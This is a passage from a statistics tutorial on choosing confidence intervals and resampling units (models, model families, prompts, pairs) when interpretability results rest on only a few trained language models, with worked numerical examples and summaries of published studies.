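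| Interval for the mean of the five invented models | Lower | Upper | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 0.336 | 0.468 | 0.132 |
| BCa | 0.336 | 0.468 | 0.132 |
| Percentile, drawing four models | 0.330 | 0.475 | 0.145 |
| Expanded percentile | 0.308 | 0.504 | 0.196 |
| t | 0.293 | 0.507 | 0.214 |
| Bootstrap-t | 0.297 | 0.535 | 0.237 |

### How the intervals perform in simulations

Hesterberg tested these methods, except BCa and the double bootstrap, on simulated data, using 10,000 samples for most sample sizes and 10,000 resamples of each sample. For normal populations, the t interval did very well, as expected, and so did bootstrap-t, even in very small samples. The percentile interval did poorly. The expanded version was much better but still poor at n = 5.

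Intervals do much worse on exponential populations. A zoo would look like this if removing a head did little damage in most models but a lot in a few. With few models, every type of interval lies entirely below θ far too often. A small sample often contains too few of the large values, which makes its mean too low and its standard deviation too small, so the interval is too low and too short. A good interval for the mean has to reach further towards the long upper tail, whereas people tend to respond to such a tail by giving the extreme values less weight.

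Bootstrap-t was substantially better than the other methods here. The t interval was more accurate than the percentile interval up to n = 34, which contradicts the common practice of using the bootstrap for small samples and the t formula for large ones. The expanded percentile interval was better than the t interval for n = 7 and above.

Even so, accurate intervals need large samples. Hesterberg calculated the sample size at which the miss rate on each side falls between 2.25% and 2.75%, within a tenth of the nominal 2.5%. For exponential data, bootstrap-t needs about 101 observations, a t interval with an explicit correction for skewness about 220, the percentile interval about 2,400 and the ordinary t interval about 4,800. If the effects were that skewed, the 50 runs per architecture in the attention-head study of Bali and colleagues would be too few for any of these methods.

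Zrimšek and Štrumbelj (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty*, included sample sizes of 4 and 8, which most simulation studies leave out. They compared eight bootstrap methods with standard formulas on several distributions and kinds of statistic, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. The double bootstrap was the best bootstrap method overall, but not in the smallest samples. For the mean, they tested 36 combinations of distribution and confidence level at each sample size and counted how often one method had clearly better coverage than the other:

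| Sample size | t interval clearly better | Double bootstrap clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 8 | 13 |
| 32 | 3 | 14 |
| 64 | 0 | 12 |

Zrimšek and Štrumbelj concede that with 4 or 8 observations, a method that assumes a distribution often performs better than the bootstrap, even when the assumption is false. They consider such samples too small to matter to most practitioners, but samples of this size are usual in interpretability.

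Zrimšek and Štrumbelj's liberal standard accepted a 95% interval if its coverage was between roughly 92.4% and 97.3%. BCa failed this standard in every two-sided test with four observations and in 89% of them with eight. Bootstrap-t failed in only half of the tests with four observations, but its endpoints were very unstable, on average about seven times as far from the ideal endpoints as those of the percentile interval. These figures combine all the statistics tested, including extreme percentiles, so they overstate the problem for a plain mean.

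### What reinforcement learning found with few runs

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, and its results vary a lot between runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) addressed the problem of having few runs in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They studied a benchmark of 26 Atari games on which most papers had used three or five runs. They recommended computing a percentile interval by resampling runs separately within each game and then summarising the scores across all the games.

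To measure the percentile interval's coverage, Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm 200 times on every game. They then drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs and counted how often the intervals contained the value from all 200. Coverage was good from about ten runs per game, but with three the intervals were too narrow. Agarwal and colleagues suggested using a higher nominal level in that case, which is the same idea as the expanded percentile interval.

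This isn't evidence that ten models are enough for a single interpretability result, because ten runs on 26 games give 260 scores, and the estimate of the spread uses all the games at once. That makes 1.96 nearly the right multiplier, but the factor √((n−1)/n) still narrows the interval. For a mean of normal scores, this factor alone would reduce coverage to just under 90% with three runs and nearly 94% with ten, which is in line with what they found for other summaries.

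A per-model effect is more like the score on a single game. Agarwal and colleagues found that percentile intervals for single-game means needed at least 20 to 30 runs to come close to 95% coverage. Game scores are often skewed or have several peaks, so coverage is worse than the normal-theory table would suggest. Ablation effects across a set of trained models could be closer to normal than game scores, or further from it.

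The group released its method as a software library, *rliable*. Researchers still use percentile intervals over a few seeds, as ViterbiPlanNet (2026) does for its planning networks. Simulations by Zrimšek and Štrumbelj are consistent with the 2021 warning. With eight observations, the percentile interval failed their liberal standard in 78% of two-sided tests.

### Regressions across a few models

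Sometimes the result is a regression slope fitted to data from many parts of a few models. Suppose the team with the five invented models records how strongly each attention head attends to the previous token and how much accuracy the model loses without that head. If each model has 16 heads, the regression has 80 points, but heads in the same model share its peculiarities. The points therefore fall into only five groups, which statisticians call *clusters*.

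Resampling whole models works badly here, because a resample may leave out the models that contain most of the variation in attention. The *wild cluster bootstrap* keeps every model and changes only the regression errors. To test whether the slope is zero, it works as follows:

1. Fit the regression with the slope fixed at zero, and keep the residuals, which are the differences between the observed and fitted losses.
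2. For each model, draw +1 or −1 with equal probability and multiply all its residuals by that number.
3. Add the changed residuals to the fitted values, which gives a new set of losses for the same heads.
4. Fit the full regression to the new losses and compute the t statistic of the slope, using a standard error that allows for clusters.
5. Repeat, and find how often the new t statistic is at least as large in absolute value as the original one.

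A confidence interval contains every slope that this test would not reject when put in place of zero.

Each model gets one random sign because giving each head its own sign would destroy the correlation between heads in the same model. *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023) describes both versions and says that separate signs may sometimes work better when there are few clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for practitioners, finds that the wild cluster bootstrap with the hypothesis imposed in step 1 is generally more accurate than resampling whole clusters. It attributes part of the advantage to keeping the predictors and cluster sizes the same in every sample.

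With G clusters there are only 2^G sign patterns, so five models give 32. One pattern leaves the data unchanged, and the opposite pattern gives a t statistic of the same size, so the two-sided P-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 6.25%. The test therefore can't reject any slope at the 5% level, and the 95% interval is infinitely wide. Six models give 64 patterns and a minimum P-value of 3.1%.

For fewer than about 12 clusters, *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) recommends drawing from six possible multipliers instead of two. Five models then have 6⁵ = 7,776 possible patterns of multipliers, so the P-value can take many more values. But the extra patterns add no evidence, and a P-value just below 5% from five models still deserves little trust.

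The method also assumes that the distribution across clusters does not have very heavy tails. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the version with random signs fails for a class of distributions with infinite variance, even with unlimited clusters. A researcher with only a handful of models cannot tell whether the population they come from has such a distribution.

### Choosing an interval

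With three to five models, the t interval, reported alongside every individual effect, is the best default for a mean. It depends on an assumption that the team cannot check with so few models, but methods without that assumption do worse at this size. The interval is wide because three models can show so little. It extends 2.5 sample standard deviations to each side of the mean, compared with 1.2 for five models and 0.7 for ten. If it includes impossible values, such as an accuracy loss of more than 100 points, the team can cut it off at the limit without losing coverage. With five models, bootstrap-t is a useful check on whether skewness might matter, but it is too erratic to be the main result.

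With six to twenty models, the t interval is still a good choice if the effects look roughly symmetric. If a few models have much larger effects than the rest, bootstrap-t is better for a mean. The expanded percentile interval suits ratios of means and other summaries without a simple standard error, although its quantiles are calculated for the mean. Medians don't need the expansion, because their percentile intervals already have about the right endpoints.

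Correlations are an exception. In simulations by Zrimšek and Štrumbelj, Fisher's interval, a standard formula that transforms the correlation before adding a margin of error, was clearly better than the double bootstrap at n = 8 but not at n = 16. They tested only normally distributed pairs, which Fisher's formula assumes.

With more than twenty models, an ordinary percentile interval is defensible for roughly symmetric effects, though the expanded version is still more accurate and requires no extra computation. For skewed effects, bootstrap-t or the double bootstrap is worth the additional computation. Even with fifty models, a long tail can make the coverage of all these intervals inaccurate, so plotting the individual effects is as necessary as it is with five.

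## What counts as an independent model

Every interval so far depends on n, the number of independent models, and n is easy to overstate. Testing five models with 16 heads each on 200 prompts can produce 16,000 rows of results, but those rows come from only five training runs. An interval computed by resampling individual rows is far too narrow for a claim about the training recipe, whichever bootstrap method is used.

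Statisticians call this mistake *pseudoreplication*, which means counting dependent measurements as if they were independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives the example of ten rats, divided between a treatment and a control group and tested on three consecutive days. A t test on all 30 scores uses 28 degrees of freedom (roughly, the independent pieces of information left for estimating the spread). A t value of 2.1 then gives a P-value of 0.045. But ten rats provide only 8 degrees of freedom, which raises the P-value for the same t value to 0.069.

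Intervals can be distorted much more. Lazic simulated ten measurements on each of two rats from a population with a mean of 50. Pooling the 20 values gives a 95% interval of [32.9, 40.2], which misses the true mean. Averaging each rat's values first gives [−46.3, 119.4], which is too wide to be useful, but data from only two rats can't justify a narrower interval.

### The design effect

The size of the error depends on how similar the measurements from one model are to each other. The *intraclass correlation* expresses this as a share of the total variance:

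ρ = σ²_B / (σ²_B + σ²_W)

Here σ²_B is the variance between the models' true effects and σ²_W is the variance of single measurements within a model. If each model supplies m measurements, the variance of the overall mean is larger than it would be for independent measurements by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula uses m − 1 because each measurement is correlated with the m − 1 others from its own model. Saravanan, Berman and Sober (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, credit the formula to the statistician Kish. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

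Suppose the team in the invented example tested each of its five models on a different set of 200 prompts. The calculation would be different if all the models shared the same prompts. On each prompt, the loss is 1 if removing the head turns a right answer into a wrong one, 0 if nothing changes, and −1 if a wrong answer becomes right. The standard deviation of these values within a model is about 0.5.

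1. The five per-model effects have a variance of 0.0074. Measuring each effect on only 200 prompts contributes 0.5²/200 = 0.00125 of this, which leaves 0.00615 as the estimate of σ²_B.
2. The intraclass correlation is 0.00615/(0.00615 + 0.25), or about 0.024.
3. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.024, or about 5.8.
4. The pooled standard error is √(0.256/1,000) = 0.016. Multiplying it by √5.8 gives 0.038.

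The corrected standard error is s/√5, the same as when each model is reduced to one number. The 1,000 measurements carry as much information about θ as roughly 173 independent ones would. A correlation of only 0.024 has this large an effect because it applies to every pair of the 200 measurements in a model.

Using 2,000 prompts per model instead of 200 would lower the standard error only from 0.038 to 0.035. With any number of prompts, the five models would be equivalent to at most 5/ρ, or about 208, independent measurements. Spreading the original 1,000 measurements over ten models, with 100 prompts each, would lower the standard error more, to about 0.029.

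The 173 should not be used to look up the t multiplier, because σ²_B is still estimated from five models and so has only four degrees of freedom. Pooling everything gives an interval of [0.369, 0.431]. Correcting only the standard error gives [0.325, 0.475], and also using the right t multiplier gives the earlier interval of [0.293, 0.507].

Two 2026 studies of language models show how much the design effect can vary. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups nearly all its measurements by prompt, because texts generated from the same prompt share its topic and difficulty. In one measurement, treating the rows as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, has only six comparisons per group, and resampling whole groups widened its intervals by 11 to 27%.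 The model ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. Both studies group by prompt or context, so even the wider intervals don't include the variation that would come from retraining the models.

Ignoring the grouping can also make an interval too wide. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power*, simulated experiments in which every animal contributes measurements both with and without a treatment. When the treatment effect varied between animals, ignoring that variation raised the false positive rate from 5% to as much as 20 to 50%. When only the animals' baselines varied, ignoring that variation reduced statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. An ablation study has the same structure, since each model runs with and without the head. Subtracting within each model removes the baseline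 differences, and resampling models then accounts for the variation in the effect.

### What models can share

Retrained networks can also depend on one another, if they have an ancestor in common. Whatever is peculiar to the ancestor shifts all its descendants in the same direction, and the spread among the descendants doesn't show that shift. For k models with one common ancestor, the variance of their mean is

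σ²_shared + σ²_own / k

An interval computed from the k models reflects only the second term. The design effect can't correct this, because estimating σ²_shared requires at least two ancestors. In every case below, the error makes the interval too narrow for the wider claim.

| Treated as independent | What they have in common | Interval too narrow for a claim about |
|---|---|---|
| Heads or features of one model | The whole training run | Other training runs |
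| Checkpoints of one run | The run and most of its history | Other training runs |
| Fine-tunes of one base model | The pretrained weights | Other base models |
| Students of one teacher | The teacher's peculiarities | Other teachers |
| Runs from the same initial weights | Those weights | Other initial weights |
| Models trained on one generated dataset | The examples that happened to be generated | New datasets from the same source |

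**Heads or features of one model.** One of the papers Lazic criticises recorded 42 neurons in one analysis and 62 in another, all from the same two monkeys. He argues that neurons in one brain share genes and a developmental history, and that two animals mainly allow descriptive statistics. Heads in one network similarly share initial weights, data and every training step. (Heads can also be negatively correlated, for example if one takes over a job that the others then stop doing. Pooling heads could then make the interval too wide.)

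Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training, and neighbouring checkpoints from one run are nearly the same model. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.9 and decays exponentially with distance, 100 checkpoints are equivalent to about five independent measurements, from 100 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9), and all five describe the same run. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) trained one model per condition and reports bootstrap intervals within each run, along with t tests across training steps. It warns that the steps are not independent and calls for at least five seeds before drawing conclusions.

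Some studies change only the data order between runs, so every model starts from the same initial weights. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard deviation of the loss is 0.0082 when everything varies and 0.0072 when only the data order varies. At face value, the difference between the two variances is the contribution of the initial weights. The mean of five runs with the same initial weights would then have a standard error about 1.6 times as large as their spread suggests. The 1.6 is very uncertain because it is based on so few models, but runs can still share a sizeable error from their initial weights even when changing the data order alone produces nearly the full spread.

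### Five fine-tuning seeds and one dataset

Subliminal learning combines several of these dependencies. A student model picks up a trait from a teacher through training data that appears unrelated to the trait. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded badly formatted output and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the sequences. They trained a control student on numbers the base model generated without the instruction. They then measured how often each student named the animal as its favourite.

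The team trained five students per trait and computed 95% t intervals across the five seeds. This was better than pooling each student's 5,000 answers, which would have been pseudoreplication. But the five seeds changed only the order of the data and the starting values of the small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adjusts. The team generated one dataset per trait, with a fixed seed, and trained all five students on it.

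The intervals therefore show how much the result would change if someone repeated the fine-tuning on the same 10,000 examples. They leave out the variation from generating a new dataset with the same teacher. The teacher's output is random, so a second dataset would contain different sequences, and five students trained on one dataset can't show how much that would change the result.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, students trained on the "elephant", "dog" and "tiger" data named those animals less often than the control students did. Elephants might transmit differently from pandas, or the team might have drawn an unusual elephant dataset. A second elephant dataset could help separate these explanations, which more fine-tuning seeds on the same dataset can't do.

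A better design would generate a new dataset for each student. With σ²_D for the variance between datasets and σ²_S for the variance between fine-tuning seeds, the variance of the mean of five students would change from

σ²_D + σ²_S/5 to (σ²_D + σ²_S)/5

The number of fine-tuning runs stays the same. The extra cost is generating the data, which was 30,000 outputs per dataset before filtering.

The size of the effect also depends on the base model. Of the three that the team tested, Qwen showed the largest effect, Gemma a smaller one and Ministral almost none. With Qwen, about 0.06% of the control student's answers named Trump, compared with about 78% for the student of a Trump-loving teacher. Even a very narrow interval around that 78% would not have predicted the result for Ministral. An interval for the average effect across base models would have n = 3, however many students each base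 model has.

### Which level to resample

The bootstrap should resample at the highest level of shared lineage over which the claim is meant to generalise. A model's *lineage* is the base model, teacher or initial weights it shares with other models.

Suppose a team fine-tunes six base models with four seeds each. For a claim about new base models, the team resamples the six base models with replacement and keeps all four fine-tunes of each one drawn. For a claim about further fine-tunes of these six, it keeps every base model and resamples the four fine-tunes within each. The interval for the first claim is usually much wider, and the paper should state which one it reports.

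The rule refers to the claim because all language models have something in common, such as text from the web, and one could otherwise object that the highest level always contains just one unit. The five invented models are independent for a claim about the team's recipe, but they would not be a sample of five for a claim about transformers in general.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a result by Abadie and colleagues that the clusters depend on how a study sampled its units and assigned treatments, and that correlation within groups is not enough to determine them. For rankings of language models, it treats each model as a cluster and warns that tests at a nominal 5% level have false positive rates of 8 to 12% with 11 to 20 models.

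Some studies have only one or two units at the level their claim is about. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating results from very few independent models as descriptions of the models tested. Such a description can still include an interval over prompts, provided the interval is labeled that way.

The lineage of published models is not always documented. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses only the weights of two models to test whether they started from independent random weights. The tests correctly identified every pair with common ancestry among all 210 pairs of 21 open models, and they still work after extensive fine-tuning of one model. But they detect inherited weights, not shared data, so two students with separate random starting weights would pass as independent even if they had learned from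 the same teacher.

### The precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists, who often record many cells in a few animals, have faced this problem for longer. Aarts and colleagues report that at least 53% of papers in five prominent neuroscience journals had data with several measurements per animal, cell or other unit.

Lazic checked the 19 papers in the August 2008 issue of *Nature Neuroscience*. Seventeen used inferential statistics, and only three of those gave enough information for a reader to check for pseudoreplication. Two of the three appeared to have it, which is 12% of the seventeen. Lazic suspected it in five of the other fourteen. His abstract reports these five as "a further 36%", which is their share of the fourteen, but they are 29% of the seventeen. He chose the issue because it illustrated the problem well, so these percentages don't estimate how common the mistake was. Hurlbert,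 who coined the term in ecology in 1984, found pseudoreplication in almost half of the ecology studies he reviewed that used inferential statistics. Later surveys in ecology found it in 32% and then 12%.

Saravanan and colleagues used simulations to measure how often treating neurons as independent produces false positives. They generated firing rates for neurons in 1,000 subjects and split the subjects at random into two equal groups, so any significant difference was a false positive. The subjects' average rates had a mean of 5 Hz and a standard deviation of 3 Hz. A t test on all the neurons gave false positives about 46% of the time with 10 neurons per subject, and almost 96% with 3,000. A t test on one average per subject stayed close to 5%. The design effect predicts the inflation. The intraclass correlation is about 0.64, so with 10 neurons per subject the standard error is 2.6 times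 too small, which implies a false positive rate of 45%.

They recommend the *hierarchical bootstrap*, which resamples subjects and then resamples neurons within each subject drawn. The *cluster bootstrap* resamples only subjects and keeps all the data from each one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes both methods for texts grouped by writer and calls the hierarchical version more conservative.

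Resampling subjects and then resampling within each subject is more conservative because it counts the noise within subjects twice. A subject's average already contains some of this noise, so the first round of resampling includes it and the second adds it again. When Saravanan and colleagues removed all differences between subjects, leaving only the noise, the error bars were about 1.4 (√2) times too wide and the false positive rate fell to 0.66%.

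With few subjects, the hierarchical bootstrap gives too many false positives. Saravanan and colleagues simulated 1 to 16 subjects per group, with 100 neurons per subject. With one subject per group, the hierarchical bootstrap was as bad as pooling all the neurons, which gave false positives around 80% of the time or more. Its false positive rate fell towards 5% as the number of subjects grew. The t test on subject averages had a rate close to 5% with two or more subjects per group, but it can't be computed with one.

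They nevertheless prefer the hierarchical bootstrap because it detected more of the real differences, especially when both the differences and the number of subjects were small. That argument is weaker than it looks, because every subject contributed the same number of neurons, so both methods estimate exactly the same difference between the groups. The bootstrap can detect more only by requiring less evidence, and at these sample sizes it also produced too many false positives. Some of its extra power, perhaps most, therefore comes from the narrow intervals described in the previous section.

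The five invented models illustrate both errors. Resampling models alone gives a standard error of 0.034, which is below the correct 0.038. Resampling prompts within each model as well raises it to just under 0.038, so the double counting happens to cancel the bootstrap's underestimate almost exactly. With 2,000 prompts per model, there would be much less noise to count twice, and the hierarchical bootstrap would give 0.032 instead of the correct 0.035. Reducing each model to one number and using the t interval is simpler.

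A reanalysis of the group's earlier work on songbirds shows how averaging at too low a level can exaggerate the evidence for an effect. In the original study, researchers changed the pitch at which birds heard one syllable of their song and reported that some other syllables shifted in the opposite direction. The data have three levels, with repetitions nested within syllables and syllables nested within birds. Pooling the repetitions gives a shift of −0.087 ± 0.003 semitones (P = 4 × 10⁻¹²⁵). Averaging over syllables gives −0.12 ± 0.06, which is borderline. The hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples birds first, gives −0.09 ± 0.09, which no longer supports a shift. Models, heads and prompts form the same three levels, so a study that averages over prompts and then treats heads as independent samples would repeat the mistake.

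Model zoos are about as small as the samples in much of biology. Kulkarni, Wang and Bertozzi (2022) write in *Analyzing nested experimental designs* that biomedical studies most often have three to five clusters. With so few, linear mixed models, which are regressions that explicitly model variation between clusters, fail to control false positives. A permutation test, which shuffles the treatment labels, cannot give a two-sided P-value below 0.1 with three clusters per group, or below about 0.03 with four. Kulkarni and colleagues get around this limit by also resampling the measurements within each cluster, and they obtain P = 0.043 on one simulated dataset with three clusters per group. They report good error rates in simulations, but the smaller P-values become possible only because of noise within the clusters, and each group still has only three clusters.

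### Measurements on pairs of models

Some interpretability results describe a pair of models, such as how similar their internal representations are or whether a tool built for one works in the other. Eleven models form 11 × 10 = 110 ordered pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each model appears in 20 of them, so an unusual model affects all 20.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, analysed these 110 pairs. One of their tools is a refusal direction, a pattern that makes a model refuse requests when added to its activations. For each pair, they fitted a linear map from the source model's activations to the target model's, using the same unlabelled prompts in both. They then used this map to transfer the source's refusal direction to the target, and measured its effect as a percentage of the effect of the target's own direction, which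 they call "recovery". They left out targets whose own tool barely worked, which avoids dividing by an effect near zero.

To compute an interval, they resampled the eleven models and weighted each pair by how often its source and target were drawn. In the usual form of this bootstrap, the weight is the product of the two counts. If model A comes up twice and model B three times, the result for A → B counts six times, as it would in a table of all the models drawn. With w for these counts and R for recovery, the estimate from one resample is

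θ̂* = Σ w_i w_j R_ij / Σ w_i w_j, summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

Armstrong and colleagues also report what happens if the bootstrap resamples the pairs as if they were independent. (The "general" map is fitted on ordinary questions only, and ARC and TruthfulQA are question-answering benchmarks.)

| Recovery (%) | Mean | Resampling pairs | Resampling models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, general map | 54 | 47 to 59 | 37 to 70 |
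| Refusal, with harmful and harmless prompts added | 102 | 101 to 103 | 99 to 106 |
| ARC, general map | 16 | 2 to 30 | −23 to 46 |
| TruthfulQA, general map | 77 | 73 to 80 | 69 to 85 |

They describe the model-level intervals as two to three times wider than the pair-level ones. In two rows, the choice of unit changes the conclusion. With pairs as the unit, the general map seems to carry some of the ARC tool's effect, and a carried refusal direction seems to work slightly better than the target's own. Neither claim holds when models are the unit. For refusal with the general map, the model-level interval is 2.75 times as wide, so the 100 usable pairs give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

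That ratio is plausible. If recovery depended only on how good each model is as a source and as a target, and those two qualities were unrelated, with no noise specific to the pair, resampling all 110 pairs would make the standard error too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Noise specific to the pair brings the factor closer to 1. Mean refusal recovery under the general map ranged from 12% to 81% across targets and from 28% to 69% across sources, so the models differ in both roles.

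The study also used five seeds to redraw the prompts and control directions, without retraining any model. Mean refusal recovery with the general map varied only between 53% and 55% across these seeds, but that range badly understates the uncertainty because it leaves out variation between trained models.

Armstrong and colleagues say they use model-level intervals throughout, but they compute a few of their intervals over pairs. For example, they report that a more flexible, nonlinear map has an advantage of 0.053 in predicting the target's activations, with an interval from 0.050 to 0.055. That interval would stay far above zero even if it were three times as wide.

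### Why a model's own duplicate has to go

A resample usually contains some models more than once, so some pairs consist of a model and its own copy. The formula above leaves these pairs out because a new study with eleven different models would never contain one, and because their results are known in advance. A tool transferred from a model to its exact copy would recover about 100%, and the distance between the two would be zero.

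Keeping pairs that join a model to its own copy would bias every resample in the same direction. With eleven models, an average of 10 of the 110 ordered pairs in a resample are duplicates of this kind. If pairs of different models average 54% and the duplicates count as 100%, the resamples centre on about 58%. With five models, one pair in five would be a duplicate on average.

Network researchers use the same rule. *Snowboot* (2019), a software package for bootstrapping networks, traces the idea of resampling a network's nodes to Snijders and Borgatti. *Bootstrapping Exchangeable Random Graphs* (2017) resamples nodes and copies their links, so two copies of one node are never linked. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) does the same for tables of distances between the brain's responses to different stimuli. It excludes the distance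 between a stimulus and itself, and in its simulations the bootstrap then estimates the variation between experiments well.

### Eleven models or five families

Resampling models is clearly better than resampling pairs, but the eleven models come from only five families: three each from Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, plus Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Under the rule, the family would be the unit for a claim about models from families outside the study.

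There are good reasons to suspect dependence within families. In a slightly larger set of 17 models, Armstrong and colleagues found that representations agree more within families than between them, with an average correlation of 0.71 against 0.53. Some models also inherit weights from others in their family. According to *Independence Tests for Language Models*, the developers of Llama-3.2-3B initialised it from a pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The eleven models include Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, but not Llama-3.2-3B.

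Armstrong and colleagues find little difference between refusal recovery within and across model families. With the general map, recovery is 58% within families and 53% across them, and it is 102% for both once the map includes harmful and harmless prompts. This suggests that being related doesn't make transfer much easier. It doesn't settle which unit to resample, because that depends on whether models from the same family tend to be similarly good sources or targets when paired with other models. All three Llamas could be easy targets for every source, and this comparison might not reveal it.

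Suppose each of the eleven models contributes one value and values within a family have a correlation of 0.5 (chosen only for illustration). The average model belongs to a family with 29/11, or about 2.6, members in the set, so the design effect is 1 + 1.6 × 0.5, or about 1.8. This makes the standard error about 1.35 times as large as it would be if the models were independent. The t multiplier also rises from 2.23 for eleven models to 2.78 for five families. Together, these changes make the interval roughly 1.7 times as wide.

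When the bootstrap resamples families, each draw takes all the models of one family. If a family is drawn twice, the bootstrap should drop every pair with one model from each copy, even when the two models differ, as with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Otherwise, it would treat pairs from the same family as pairs from two different families. Pairs within one copy stay and count once for each copy.

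The refusal result with the added prompts would probably hold under this change, since all ten targets had a mean recovery of at least 97%. The 54% for the general map is much less secure. Its interval of 37% to 70% is reasonable for new models from these five families, but it should be wider for a model from a sixth family.

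## Comparing two training recipes when prompts are sampled too

Researchers often want to compare two training recipes, for example to learn whether removing the previous-token head does less damage after a change to the training data. They have two small sets of models and usually test every model on the same prompts. If the conclusion should hold for new prompts as well as new models, the interval has to account for the uncertainty from sampling both.

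In a *crossed* design, every model gets the same prompts, so the results fill a table with one row per prompt and one column per model. In a *nested* design, each model gets its own prompts, as in the earlier calculation of the design effect.

### When more prompts stop helping

In a crossed design, the result of model j on prompt i splits into four parts:

ℓ_ij = θ + a_j + b_i + c_ij

Here a_j is the amount by which model j's average effect differs from θ, and b_i is the amount by which prompt i's average over all models differs from θ. The interaction c_ij is everything else, such as a prompt on which the head matters in some models but not in others. With n_s models and n_x prompts, the variance of the overall mean is

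Var(θ̂) = σ²_S/n_s + σ²_X/n_x + σ²_SX/(n_s × n_x)

Using more prompts shrinks the prompt and interaction terms, but not the model term. In a nested design, each model is tested on new prompts, so the prompt term is also divided by n_s × n_x.

For the five invented models with separate prompts, increasing the number of prompts per model from 200 to 20,000 reduces the standard error only from 0.038 to 0.035. Adding more prompts would barely reduce it further, because nearly all of the remaining error comes from the model term. Using ten models instead of five, with 200 prompts each, reduces the standard error from 0.038 to 0.027.

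With shared prompts, the calculation also needs to know how the variance within a model, 0.25, splits. Suppose that 0.10 comes from prompts that are sensitive in every model and 0.15 is interaction (both values are invented). The standard errors are then:

| Models | Prompts per model | Separate prompts | Shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
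| 5 | 20,000 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.027 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.012 | 0.025 |

With 200 shared prompts, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.10/200), or 0.022, however many models are trained. With five models, adding more prompts soon helps very little. Once the terms that depend on prompts add up to a tenth of the model term, removing them entirely would lower the standard error by less than 5%. In this example, that happens at about 400 separate prompts per model, or about 1,060 shared prompts.

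Sharing prompts also hides part of the error. If the 200 prompts happen to be unusually sensitive, the effects in all five models rise together and their spread doesn't show it. An interval from the spread between models would use a standard error of about 0.037 here instead of 0.043. That interval is right for a claim about these 200 prompts, which may be all that a team needs if the prompts are a fixed benchmark. For a claim about new prompts, the standard error can come from the table of results:

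SE² = s²_models/n_s + s²_prompts/n_x − s²_rest/(n_s × n_x)

The first variance is the variance of the column averages, and the second is the variance of the row averages. The third is the variance of what remains in the table after subtracting both sets of averages, computed with (n_s − 1)(n_x − 1) degrees of freedom. The formula subtracts this third variance because the column and row averages each include the interaction, so adding the first two terms counts it twice. With few models, the t multiplier for n_s − 1 degrees of freedom is a reasonable, slightly cautious choice.

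It is usually better to compare two recipes on the same prompts. If a prompt affects the result equally under both recipes, its effect cancels out of the difference, so the prompt term reflects only how much the difference varies across prompts.

### Paired and unpaired models

Researchers can nearly always test two recipes on the same prompts, but the recipes can share models only if one starts from the models of the other. Suppose the team with the five invented models trains each of them further on new text, then again measures the effect of removing the head. The effects were 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.44 and 0.52 before the further training and 0.22, 0.29, 0.33, 0.35 and 0.46 after it, with the models in the same order. The comparison is *paired* because each original model gives a value before and a value after.

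The five differences are −0.08, −0.05, −0.07, −0.09 and −0.06. Their mean is −0.07, with a 95% t interval of [−0.090, −0.050]. If the same ten numbers came from ten unrelated models, the comparison would be *unpaired*, and the interval would be [−0.197, 0.057]. Pairing narrows the interval this much because models with large effects before the extra training still have large effects after it, and the subtraction removes that variation between models.

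Using the same seed numbers for two recipes doesn't by itself make their runs usefully paired. If the architectures differ, the same seed generally produces unrelated initial weights, so subtracting one run's result from the other's removes little shared variation.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues developed a bootstrap for crossed designs, the *Multi-Bootstrap*, to go with their 25 BERT models. For one recipe, it works as follows:

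1. Draw n_s models from the zoo with replacement.
2. Separately, draw n_x prompts with replacement.
3. Average the results of all the drawn models on all the drawn prompts.
4. Repeat many times and use the spread of these averages around the original one.

As in the bootstrap for pairs of models, each result's weight is the product of two counts, in this case the number of times its model was drawn and the number of times its prompt was drawn. Drawing individual table cells instead would be pseudoreplication.

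For two recipes, each resample gives a difference between two averages. In a paired comparison, both recipes use the same draw of models and the same draw of prompts. In an unpaired comparison, each recipe gets its own draw of models, but both use the same draw of prompts. Drawing the models separately assumes that the errors from the two sets of seeds are uncorrelated. If they are positively correlated, the interval is too wide. Sellam and colleagues see little reason to expect a negative correlation.

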